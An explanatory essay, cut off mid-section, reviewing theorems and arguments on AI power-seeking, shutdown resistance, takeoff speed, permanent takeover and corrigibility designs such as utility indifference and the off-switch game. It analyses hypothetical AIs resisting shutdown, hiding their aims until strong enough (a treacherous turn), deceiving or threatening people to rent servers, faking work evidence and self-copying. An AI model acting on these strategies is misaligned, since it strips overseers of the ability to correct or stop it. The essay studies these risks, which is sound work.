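The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe decisions made one after another. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. A reward function R assigns a number to every state. A reward t steps away counts for γ<sup>t</sup> of its full value, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is a choice of action in every state that maximizes the expected sum of these discounted rewards. As γ approaches 1, the agent cares only about its long-run average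 reward.

Turner and colleagues kept the world fixed and asked what optimal policies look like as the reward function varies. They defined the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total reward an optimal policy earns starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent did not choose its starting state, and the fraction in front rescales the result to the scale of a single reward.

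Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or keep running and move to any one of three other end states, where it will stay. Each of the four states, including shutdown, has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will choose the state with the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to have it, so staying on is best for three reward functions in four. If there were 99 end states other than shutdown, staying on would be best for 99 per cent of reward functions.

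The room also has more power than shutdown. At γ = 1, shutdown's power is 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the room's power is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

The theorem rests on a symmetry, so it doesn't require random draws. A reward function that assigns 4 to shutdown, 3 to A, 2 to B and 1 to C makes shutdown optimal. There are 24 ways to arrange these numbers among the four end states. The 4 lands on shutdown in six of them and on A, B or C in the other 18. Turner and colleagues call the full set of arrangements an orbit. They count an action as optimal for most reward functions if, in every orbit, it is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the alternative is.

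They proved that an agent maximising its long-run average reward tends, in this sense, to end up in the larger of two sets of lasting outcomes. One set counts as larger if swapping some states around would fit the other inside it. The two sets must also be suitably separate from the agent's remaining options. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could stay forever in at least two other states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while a living player can reach thousands of lasting outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though hardly any resemble the game's real score.

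In the general result, "most" means only that at least half of each orbit favours the larger set or is neutral. The three-quarters figure applies to the simple fork. The theorem also doesn't imply that agents always go where they have more power. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the action that led to more power (3/4 versus 2/3) was optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because for most of them it was a detour.

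The share of reward functions that favour staying on also depends on the agent's patience. In the fork example, going right earns the room's reward m for one step and then M, the highest reward among the three end states, forever. Weighted by the discount rate, this is worth (1 − γ)m + γM per step, while shutdown is worth r. Since r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that it is below a given number in that range equals that number. The share that favours staying on is therefore the average of (1 − γ)m + γM, which is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4.

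| Discount rate γ | Share favouring staying on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% |
| 1 | 75% |

An agent that looks only one step ahead is no more likely to resist shutdown than to accept it. Turner and colleagues found the same even split in their example when the discount factor γ was 0.

### Random rewards and trained systems

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers do not choose rewards at random and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

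Choosing the rewards differently can reverse the result. In the same example, suppose the designers fix the reward for shutdown at 0.9 and the other three end states get uniformly random rewards between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then best whenever all three random rewards fall below 0.9, which happens 73 per cent of the time (0.9 cubed), so most reward functions now favour shutdown. If shutdown's reward is random too, but the agent's goal doesn't distinguish between A, B and C, so that all three have the same random reward, the proportion of reward functions that favour staying on drops from 75 per cent to 50. Turner and colleagues replied that designers do try to specify good rewards, but that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

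Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, counts goals differently. It calls a strategy convergent if the best plans for most goals with a short description would use it. "Make paperclips" has a short description, but a goal that assigns a separate random number to every state of the world does not. The paperclip goal gives a reason to resist shutdown without any need to count rearrangements, because a machine that is off makes fewer paperclips unless someone else would make them, just as the chess robot plays fewer games when it is off. The theorem is most useful as a reply to the charge of anthropomorphism, because it derives the tendency to resist shutdown without assuming human-like motives. It gives little guidance on how likely a particular system is to resist.

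In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the requirement that the agent behave optimally. They considered any procedure that takes a parameter and produces a choice, and called it retargetable from outcome A to outcome B if rearranging the parameter can switch its choice from A to B. One of their examples takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It has no goals and does no planning, yet five of its six settings lead to B. They proved that for most parameter settings, retargetable procedures choose from the larger set of outcomes, and staying alive usually gives access to the larger set.

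This brings the mathematics closer to machine learning, where the parameter could be a choice developers make about training. A company that can train the same model to do thousands of different jobs has a highly retargetable procedure, even if the model does none of them perfectly. But the result still concerns all the agents that different settings would produce, taken together. Elstner, commenting in an online discussion of the paper, agreed that Turner's theorems don't show that a particular trained agent will seek power, though he thought later work by Victoria Krakovna came closer.

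Turner and Tadepalli also described a "stubborn" procedure that picks A whatever the parameter. Their theorem does not apply to it because it isn't retargetable. A system that always obeyed a shutdown command, whatever job its developers had trained it for, would be stubborn in this sense, and some later designs for corrigible machines are meant to do something similar. The theorem does not show whether developers can build such a system, or whether it would keep obeying as it became more capable.

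### What is useful and what is worth pursuing

Bostrom's thesis moves from the claim that something would help an agent to the claim that the agent will probably pursue it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objected to this step in *Instrumental Divergence*, pointing out that although being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many ends, that doesn't make it sensible to try to become one. The attempt would probably fail, and it would take time worth more to Gallow than the money.

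One reply is that such things would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answered that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is assuming something about the agent's desires. This answer is only partly convincing, because one drawback, the chance of failure, depends on ability as well as desire, and a superintelligence would by definition be more able than any billionaire.

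Much as Turner and colleagues had done, Gallow then drew the desires of an imaginary superintelligence called Sia at random and worked out which choices they would make rational. An option counted as convergent if Sia was more likely to choose it than she would be if she picked among her options at random. Gallow found that Sia is biased towards options that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, and give her more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, new technology or resources.

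This is consistent with the fork example. Staying on is the better choice three times in four there because it keeps three end states open, which is Gallow's third bias. If the agent had to choose between shutdown and one permanent task, random desires would favor each option equally often. Survival is valuable to such an agent only because of the choices it allows. A working machine usually has many more choices ahead of it than one that is off, so in practice keeping choices open will often mean staying on.

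The bias against options that depend on chance could favour either shutdown or resistance. If the desire for each outcome is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a coin toss between two outcomes beats two certain options only 29 per cent of the time, because averaging makes a very high score less likely. Resistance has this disadvantage when a machine might fail to escape, since shutdown is comparatively certain, but not when the machine is sure it would succeed.

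Gallow concluded that the three biases give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. He assumed for the sake of argument that desires are random, but thought it fair to object that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task. Such training could make a system safer, but wanting to do its task was also enough to give the chess robot a reason to resist shutdown.

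The philosopher Thorstad argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading theorems face five challenges. Like Gallow, Thorstad separates Bostrom's thesis into two claims, that certain things would help agents realise their goals and that agents will pursue those things. A follow-up, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), stresses that agents have several goals and won't always pursue one at the expense of all the others. To show that agents would disempower humanity, one would have to show that they care so little about the consequences that they would accept this to gain power.

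How much this objection weakens the four-step claim depends on the first step. An indifferent agent would care very little about disempowering people in itself, though it might hold back because of its other goals. The objection is much stronger against anyone who infers power-seeking directly from intelligence, because an agent that cared even moderately about people might refuse to take control from them.

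Another critic, Sharadin, considers what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, he examines two kinds of answer, one based on raising the probability of the goal and one based on how well the action fits it, and argues that neither supports the dangerous form of convergence. The chess robot can choose without such a theory, because it only has to compare the games it expects to play if it stays on with those it expects to play if it doesn't.

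Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, noted that worries about alignment often combine two claims: that artificial agents have some unwanted tendencies by default, and that developers will struggle to make sure they have removed all of these tendencies before deployment. Instrumental convergence bears mainly on the first claim. Tarsney counted self-preservation as a form of power-seeking, since a dead agent has no power to pursue its goals. But a default tendency toward self-preservation is dangerous only if it survives developers' attempts to train it away. Omohundro had included the same condition in his definition of a drive.

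### Whether agents must protect their goals

An agent has a reason to resist shutdown to preserve itself, and to resist correction to protect its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) disputed the second reason, arguing that an agent does not violate instrumental rationality by abandoning or changing its goal. A student who wants to become a concert pianist but never practises is irrational, because she isn't taking the means to her own end. But if she gives up the ambition, she no longer has that end, so she isn't failing to take the means to it.

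*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* may be right about what rationality requires, but an agent could protect its goals even if rationality did not require it to. A commenter in the paper's online discussion suggested that AI systems could plausibly judge the whole future by their present goals. In symbols, the agent would maximise the expected sum of V<sub>0</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>), where V<sub>0</sub> is its present way of scoring states and s<sub>t</sub> is the state at each later time t. Häggström's paperclip maximiser judges changes to its goal this way, so it would usually refuse them. The commenter added that humans are roughly like this and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI systems that are not.

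The objection is stronger for an agent that scores each moment by the goal it has at that moment, because that agent has no such reason to object to a change of goal. Gallow's result counts against the objection, since preserving desires was the one item on Bostrom's list that random desires did favour. But there are exceptions. Gallow imagined an agent that wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes it want to press the left one again, so the agent serves its original goal best by giving it up.

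Southan and colleagues challenge only one of the convergent goals. If they are right, a machine might accept new instructions and still resist being shut down, because it cannot carry out any instructions while it is off.

### Avoiding shutdown and seizing power

A reason to avoid shutdown may be very weak, and having one is far from having a reason to take over the world. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents with γ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they didn't prove it and acknowledged having no formal account of when seeking power means taking it from somebody else. Gallow argued that if power means the ability to pursue one's own ends, nobody can know what power looks like for Sia without knowing her ends, and her gaining it need not reduce anyone else's power.

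One of Gallow's examples is an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology or hoarding resources would delay the milk. Suppose a slightly different robot scores 1 if the milk arrives today and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody switches it off on the way. If it leaves its off switch alone, its expected score is 0.99. It has a reason to disable the switch, but doing so would raise its expected score by only 0.01, so even a small risk or drawback would outweigh that reason.

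Now suppose the robot could try to seize all power, with a probability q of success, and that failure would mean destruction and no milk. The attempt is worth q, so it beats cooperation only if q is above 0.99. If a paperclip maximiser with no upper limit expects to make a million paperclips under human control and a trillion after a takeover, it should try whenever q is above one in a million. Both agents have a reason to avoid shutdown, but the milk robot has almost nothing to gain from a takeover.

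A limited goal is not a complete safeguard, however, because the robot's threshold is high but reachable. Bostrom gave the example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would carry on if it could get the resources without giving anything up and had no better use for its time. An agent that maximises its probability of success is never certain enough to stop. The limit on its goal restrains it only while taking more power means giving something up or carries a risk larger than the remaining doubt.

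A deadline can do more to weaken the reason for a takeover. If the milk is worthless after five o'clock and nothing later matters to the robot, a takeover that would finish at six is no use to it. Discounting the future has a weaker effect. Bostrom considered an agent that cares exponentially less about later resources and found that it could still keep expanding through space, because it would also care less about the resources used to launch a probe in the distant future.

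An agent therefore has the strongest reason to seize power when it has open-ended goals, can expand using few resources and faces no serious rivals. Bostrom acknowledged that agents without the right technology might not find expansion worthwhile, and that competitors of similar strength would complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understood. He also warned against relying on good behaviour that depends on circumstances. With the figures above, the milk robot would cooperate while its chance of a successful takeover stayed at 98 per cent. If new abilities raised that chance to 99.5 per cent, it would have reason to attempt a takeover, even though its goal had not changed.

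## Why a takeover was expected to be permanent, 2008 to 2022

A paperclip maximiser that stood to gain a millionfold from seizing power might try it even with a very small chance of success. If it won, people might later overthrow it. The last two steps of the four-step claim rule out both defeat and later overthrow, so they need one argument that a machine could gain enough power to defeat everybody else, and another that it could keep that power permanently.

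### Whether one system could outrun the world

Good's intelligence explosion would give a machine overwhelming power only if nobody else kept pace with it. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and again in person in 2011. The main question in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, which collects the exchange, was whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, an event nicknamed "foom". Hanson thought the change would be gradual, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected many people to improve many technologies over decades or centuries, with each invention helping with the next, as gears led to steam engines and then to railways.

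Hanson's view implied that a misaligned system would face rivals almost as capable as itself, while Yudkowsky's implied that a system in one laboratory could become unbeatable before anyone else reacted. Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson, expecting no "dramatic first-mover advantage" if superintelligence arrived at all. It also objected to the debate's method, arguing that people learn more about the world by observing it than by imagining it.

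The value of a head start depends on the shape of growth. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom modelled the rate at which a system's intelligence rises as the effort that goes into improving it, divided by the effort that each unit of improvement takes. He called the second quantity recalcitrance. Suppose that human researchers supply one unit of effort and the system supplies I units, where I is its intelligence, and that improvement gets easier in proportion to I. Then:

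dI/dt = k(1 + I)I

Let k be such that the researchers alone would double I every 18 months, the historical rate that Bostrom assumed, according to a *Summary* of a later critique. If I starts at 1, it doubles in about 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These match the figures that Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives for Bostrom's model. Now add a rival on exactly the same path, one month behind:

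| Months since the start | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 8% |
| 12 | 3.85 | 3.23 | 19% |
| 17 | 25.5 | 12.5 | 2 times |
| 17.9 | 259 | 23 | 11 times |

The leader started earlier than its rival but has no better ideas. If both had doubled every 18 months, the leader would have stayed 4 per cent ahead. The model leaves out anything that helps a rival catch up, such as buying, copying or stealing the leader's improvements. One of Hanson's posts in the debate was titled "Shared AI Wins".

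Thorstad doubts that growth this fast could last. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit growth. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the rest, the algorithm will run at most ten times faster. Better chips also require mines, factories and energy. Exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in performance across chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding.

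More effort can make up for harder research. Thorstad's own example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, yet the doubling continued because the industry spent much more on research. AI systems that did research could increase the effort by far more than that. Bottlenecks would be harder for them to overcome, since a factory takes time to build however many researchers there are.

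Thorstad challenged defenders of an intelligence explosion to produce a measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, now has a candidate called the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cited METR's earlier estimate that the time horizon doubles every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though a correction that March cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires an 80 per cent success rate.

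At four months per doubling, a thousandfold increase takes a little over three years. That is hard to reconcile with a change that unfolds over many decades, but it doesn't establish that an explosion is under way. A model that can do tasks ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as intelligent, and heavy investment could shorten the doubling time for a while without any self-improvement. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so they can't show whether the strongest models of 2026 are still speeding up. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model of population growth that fitted past data well but predicted an infinite population by 2026, when the actual figure is a little over eight billion.

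Steady doubling every four months would turn a one-month lead into an advantage of about 19 per cent, which would be large in business but probably not enough to conquer the world.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the treacherous turn

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in power large enough to achieve complete world domination. Nuclear weapons make such a lead hard to get today, because a country that has them can destroy an attacker. Amadori and colleagues list technologies that AI might produce to remove this obstacle, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, much better missile defences and large swarms of coordinated drones.

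An agent that used its advantage could establish a singleton, which Bostrom defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, "capable of preventing any threats to its own existence and supremacy". A democratic world government or a machine could be a singleton. A ruler that its subjects can overthrow is not a singleton, so anyone who says that a successful AI would become one still has to explain how it would stay in power.

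Many people who expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage think a government or company would hold it. Amadori and colleagues point out that this assumes developers can keep control of a superintelligence, which people who fear extinction deny. Amadori and colleagues also doubt that a country that won the AI race would necessarily remain stable internally.

People have their best chance to correct a misaligned system while it is weak, but they may not know that it needs correcting. In 2014 Bostrom described a treacherous turn, in which a system with an unchanged goal behaves well while people can stop it and turns against them once it is strong enough to win. Later writers drew on this idea to argue that people would get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence.

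A treacherous turn requires very good concealment. Suppose people think a system is equally likely to be aligned or treacherous, and that an aligned system would pass every test. If a treacherous system would also pass every test, people learn nothing from testing. But if it has a 1 per cent chance of revealing its aims in each test, it has a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 in a row. After 300 passes, people could lower their estimate that the system is treacherous from 50 per cent to about 5. A treacherous system would therefore have to become good at hiding its aims before people caught it showing them. Testing would help only if people acted on what they found.

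### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone without being superintelligent or having a large technological lead. He argued that systems about as capable as humans could do this if there were enough of them.

His estimate used the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running one. He adapted figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra and assumed that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036. Training it would take about 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP (basic arithmetic operations), and running one copy would take about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10<sup>30</sup> / 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years,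 or it could run about 300 million copies for a year each.

Three hundred million copies would be more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, reserves included, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money and rent more hardware, and their numbers might soon reach billions. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be only 30 million of them. However, *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a critique by a self-described non-specialist, found the conclusion plausible and judged that it did not depend on such large numbers of copies.

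Karnofsky thought the AIs would protect themselves from being switched off by first securing a "headquarters", meaning property where they could run safely. They might get people to rent servers for them by paying, deceiving or threatening them, or stay on a company's own machines and fake evidence that they were doing the company's work. From there they could earn money, develop weapons and build robots with hidden controls. Once they could do enough damage, governments might hesitate to attack them, as they now hesitate to attack some small countries. Detailed plans for finding and shutting down such AIs came later.

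Keeping the number of AIs small would not necessarily prevent this. If the world had plenty of spare computing power, one system that broke out through a security hole could copy itself, recruit a few people and keep growing. Karnofsky also expected warning signs, such as scattered cases of AIs caught stealing or lying, but doubted that these would make the world stop using AI. He compared the situation to a revolution, in which people can go very quickly from obeying to fighting once they see that enough others will join them.

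The comparison with revolutions also shows that the argument depends on the AIs working together, since revolutions often fail because the rebels don't trust each other or want different things. Karnofsky assumed that the AIs would coordinate against humanity and left the reasons for other essays. He considered the objection that many companies and governments would have their own AIs to defend them. He replied that this balance of power would not help if the AIs had different goals from humans and were willing to work together. But part of the objection is that they might not be willing. AIs from rival developers could have conflicting goals, and some might achieve more of theirs by helping people than by joining a revolt.

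### Why a regime might never fall

Even a complete victory may be short-lived. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) asked what had ended past regimes and whether the same causes would still end regimes once artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. They defined AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, so their argument does not require superintelligence either.

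Foreign enemies conquer some regimes, but a world government would have none. Software also does not grow old and die as human leaders do. This advantage may be small, because an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would last only four years longer without ageing. New technologies shift power and change people's values, as the printing press did by helping Protestantism spread, but a regime that is already far ahead might absorb such changes. Other regimes fall when soldiers or police refuse to defend them, which would not happen if the soldiers and police were loyal machines.

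Finnveden and colleagues made three claims about what AGI would make possible:

1. People could preserve detailed goals far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build institutions, staffed by AGI, that would very probably pursue those goals until something external stopped them or the goals themselves required them to stop.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and enabled it to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

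The first claim is the easiest to support. A computer can keep several copies of a file, compare them and repair any that differ. The chance that random damage changes most of the copies falls exponentially as their number grows. Computers can also protect calculations by running each part on several machines and passing on the most common answer. Both methods work only when errors are independent. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys everything in it, so the institution would also keep copies in many places around the world. Instead of a written constitution, it could store whole minds and ask them about cases that nobody had foreseen.

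Storing a goal perfectly doesn't help if the systems in charge stop following it. These systems have to keep learning about the world, and if their goals are mixed up with their habits and beliefs, as human goals seem to be, learning might change their goals. For important decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, whose goals would not have had time to drift. But the copy would still need to learn about the case, which could also change its values. The institution could therefore brief several copies in different ways and let them discuss the decision. If some idea kept changing their values, the institution could ban it. In the extreme, it could halt all progress in philosophy and technology.

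The institution could also let copies vote. Suppose five copies decide independently and each is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong if at least three of them are:

P = 10(0.01)<sup>3</sup>(0.99)<sup>2</sup> + 5(0.01)<sup>4</sup>(0.99) + (0.01)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.00001

If the copies made errors independently, a majority of five would be wrong in about one decision in 100,000, and a majority of seven in about one in three million. But identical copies are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If a misleading argument fooled all five at once in just one decision in 1,000, the majority would be wrong about 100 times as often as with independent errors, and adding more copies would hardly help. Finnveden and colleagues recommended using voting only to protect against drift that is effectively random. For systematic errors, they relied on testing and on supervision by copies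 that had not seen the same information.

To deal with human opponents, the institution could assign a loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together probably matched or exceeded the processing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the world economy then produced. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At those rates, the annual bill would be between $117 trillion and $2.3 trillion after ten years. Finnveden and colleagues also expected AGI to make the world much richer. They thought watching everyone would be unnecessary if the institution could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. Their main worry was cybersecurity,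 because a single hack might disable a highly centralised system everywhere.

They argued that such an institution was feasible, but did not argue that anyone was likely to build it. Their argument for its survival assumes that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and does not show how anyone would gain that dominance. Even a dominant institution might meet a stronger alien civilisation, and it would eventually run out of usable energy. They were most confident about stability on Earth for millions of years, since an institution willing to give up all progress could avoid most sources of change. Alien civilisations aside, they thought it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

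### From an institution to a misaligned AI

Finnveden and colleagues designed their institution for people who choose its goals and build it carefully. They said they would not discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. But much of their argument also applies to a misaligned AI that has already taken over. It could store copies of itself around the world, survive disasters that would starve people, and watch for rebellions. If its copies shared its goals, it would also have loyal staff from the start.

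Copies of an AI might not share its goals. Finnveden and colleagues noted that copies of a human brain could come into conflict because each would want its own happiness. Copies of an AI trained to seek its own reward could conflict for the same reason. If the AI wanted helpers more capable than itself, it would also have to align them, a problem its own developers had failed to solve. But it would have more time than they did, and with no rivals left, it could rely on systems it understood, even if they were inefficient.

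The AI's goals could also drift, particularly if training had given it a loose collection of tendencies instead of one clear goal. An agent that judges the future by its present goals has a reason to prevent this with resets and votes, but other agents might let their goals change many times. Stable rule by a misaligned AI is therefore less certain than stable rule by an institution whose builders planned for stability.

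The four-step claim, however, does not require the AI's goals to stay the same. If its goal changed from paperclips to staples, people would be no closer to regaining power. They would benefit only if the AI came to value human freedom, or if its copies fought each other and gave people a chance to regain control. Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by whether powerful actors are likely to adopt different values, whereas the irreversibility of a loss of control depends on what people without power are able to do. The world could keep changing forever without those people being able to regain control. If the AI had killed everyone, the loss would be permanent even if its regime later collapsed.

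If people survived, small chances of recovery would add up. With a 1 per cent chance of regaining power in each century, people would have an even chance of doing so within about 6,900 years and would almost certainly succeed within a million. To make the loss strictly permanent, the AI would have to keep reducing the chance per century. But 6,900 years is longer than recorded history, so a regime much weaker than the one in *AGI and Lock-in* could still make the loss irreversible on any timescale that matters to people.

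### Competition between powers

Before *AGI and Lock-in* appeared, Karnofsky had relied on lock-in for part of his argument that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), he named lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of that argument and admitted that he was "far from confident" in his reasoning. He thought technology could remove most of what had made past societies change, including ageing, natural disasters and rulers' inability to see what their subjects were doing. The exception was competition, because a government with complete control at home could still face attack from outside.

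This criticism had appeared on Hanson's blog. As Karnofsky reports it, competition would continue, and the population would grow until the world was full of beings that had to work almost their whole lives to survive. Karnofsky replied that competition might end. The first developer of an AI that automates science could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, the major powers could divide space among themselves, or settlements in space might prove easier to defend than to attack.

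The first of these replies depends on something close to the explosion that Thorstad doubts. The others don't, but they require rival powers to keep an agreement or physics to favour defenders. Karnofsky also argued that a society that has not locked anything in can still do so later, while one that succeeds even once may never be able to undo it. Over a long enough period, this makes some kind of lock-in more likely, although a rival that keeps attacking could prevent any one regime from completing it.

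Competition might not help people even if it lasted. If machines that worked harder and fought better kept displacing those that did not, humans would probably be among the first displaced, without any single machine having to defeat them. Work on gradual disempowerment later developed this possibility. Hanson's objection is therefore much stronger against the idea that one AI would rule forever than against the idea that people would never regain power. People could regain it through competition only if they still had something that one of the competing powers needed.

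## Designing a machine that accepts correction, 2015 to 2026

The argument that an AI takeover would be permanent assumes that the AI resists shutdown and correction. If a superintelligence accepted both, people could take back control however powerful it had become. From 2015, researchers tried to describe such a machine mathematically. Their designs differ mainly in what the machine would gain or lose by being switched off.

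### Corrigibility and utility indifference

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give an agent a reason not to. A corrigible agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them do so. It doesn't deceive or manipulate them. If its off switch breaks, it repairs the switch or at least reports the fault. Any agents it builds must also be corrigible.

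They studied a small version of the problem, an agent with one shutdown button. The programmers have a first attempt at describing what they want, a utility function U<sub>N</sub> that may contain mistakes, and a second function U<sub>S</sub> that rewards shutting down. They need to combine these into a single function U that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
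2. It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It has reason to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues U<sub>N</sub>.

A fixed reward for shutting down does not work. Suppose the agent expects normal operation to be worth 100. If shutdown is worth 50, the agent gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button, and if shutdown is worth 150, it gains by getting them to press it. Soares and colleagues thought the higher reward could be very dangerous, because an agent that could not reach the button might deliberately cause harm to make people press it.

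A reward of exactly 100 works only while the agent's prospects stay the same. If it wins a lottery and now expects 500 from normal operation, it has a reason to guard the button again. Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong of Oxford developed, adjusts the reward as the agent's prospects change. (The name refers to the agent's attitude to its off switch, which is a separate matter from indifference to human welfare.) In the simplest version, the agent takes an action a, observes whether anyone presses the button, and then acts once more. Its utility is:

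U = U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button

U = U<sub>S</sub> + f(a) if somebody presses it

f(a) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | not pressed, a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | pressed, a]

Here E is the average value the agent expects. If it expects 100 from normal operation and 1 from shutting down, f is 99 and the total is 100 whether or not somebody presses the button. After the lottery win, f rises to 499 and the total is 500 either way. The agent will therefore never give up any expected value to change the probability of a press. It still shuts down if somebody presses the button, because f depends only on its earlier action and it can then improve only U<sub>S</sub>.

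Soares and colleagues found that this agent has no incentive to keep its off switch working. Imagine that it is writing software for the heavy machinery on a building site, and that including an emergency stop would cost it 1 unit of U<sub>N</sub>:

| | Normal operation | Shutdown before adjustment | Adjustment f | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an emergency stop | 99 | 1 | 98 | 99 |
| Without one | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

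Pressing the button without the stop would be a disaster by the programmers' measure, but the adjustment compensates the agent in full, so the agent leaves out the stop to save 1 unit. It would do so for any saving, however small. As the agent acquired hardware and rewrote its own code, the button would control less and less of it.

Another flaw is that the adjustment makes the agent plan as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button.

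*AGI Safety Literature Review* describes agents designed to behave as if they will never be shut down or modified, and notes that Q-learning, a common training method, has a similar effect. Such an agent has no reason to resist being shut down, but it also has no reason to keep its off switch working.

Soares and colleagues also doubted that "shut down" has a clear meaning for an agent in the middle of a construction project. If it immediately stopped controlling its cranes, it might endanger people nearby, but if it dismantled the building first, parts of the agent would have to keep running for days. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Switching off one system may not stop a process that involves several others, or reverse what people have already done with its outputs. Even a perfectly obedient machine could therefore cause damage that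 continues after it is shut down.

### The Off-Switch Game

Utility indifference at best makes an agent neutral about its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a way to give an agent a reason to keep the switch. Their robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it isn't sure what she wants, and she can't write down her preferences accurately enough to tell it.

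The human and the robot are the two players. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human, and it moves first. It has three options:

- It can act without asking, which gives her U.
- It can switch itself off, which gives her 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which gives her U, or switches it off, which gives her 0.

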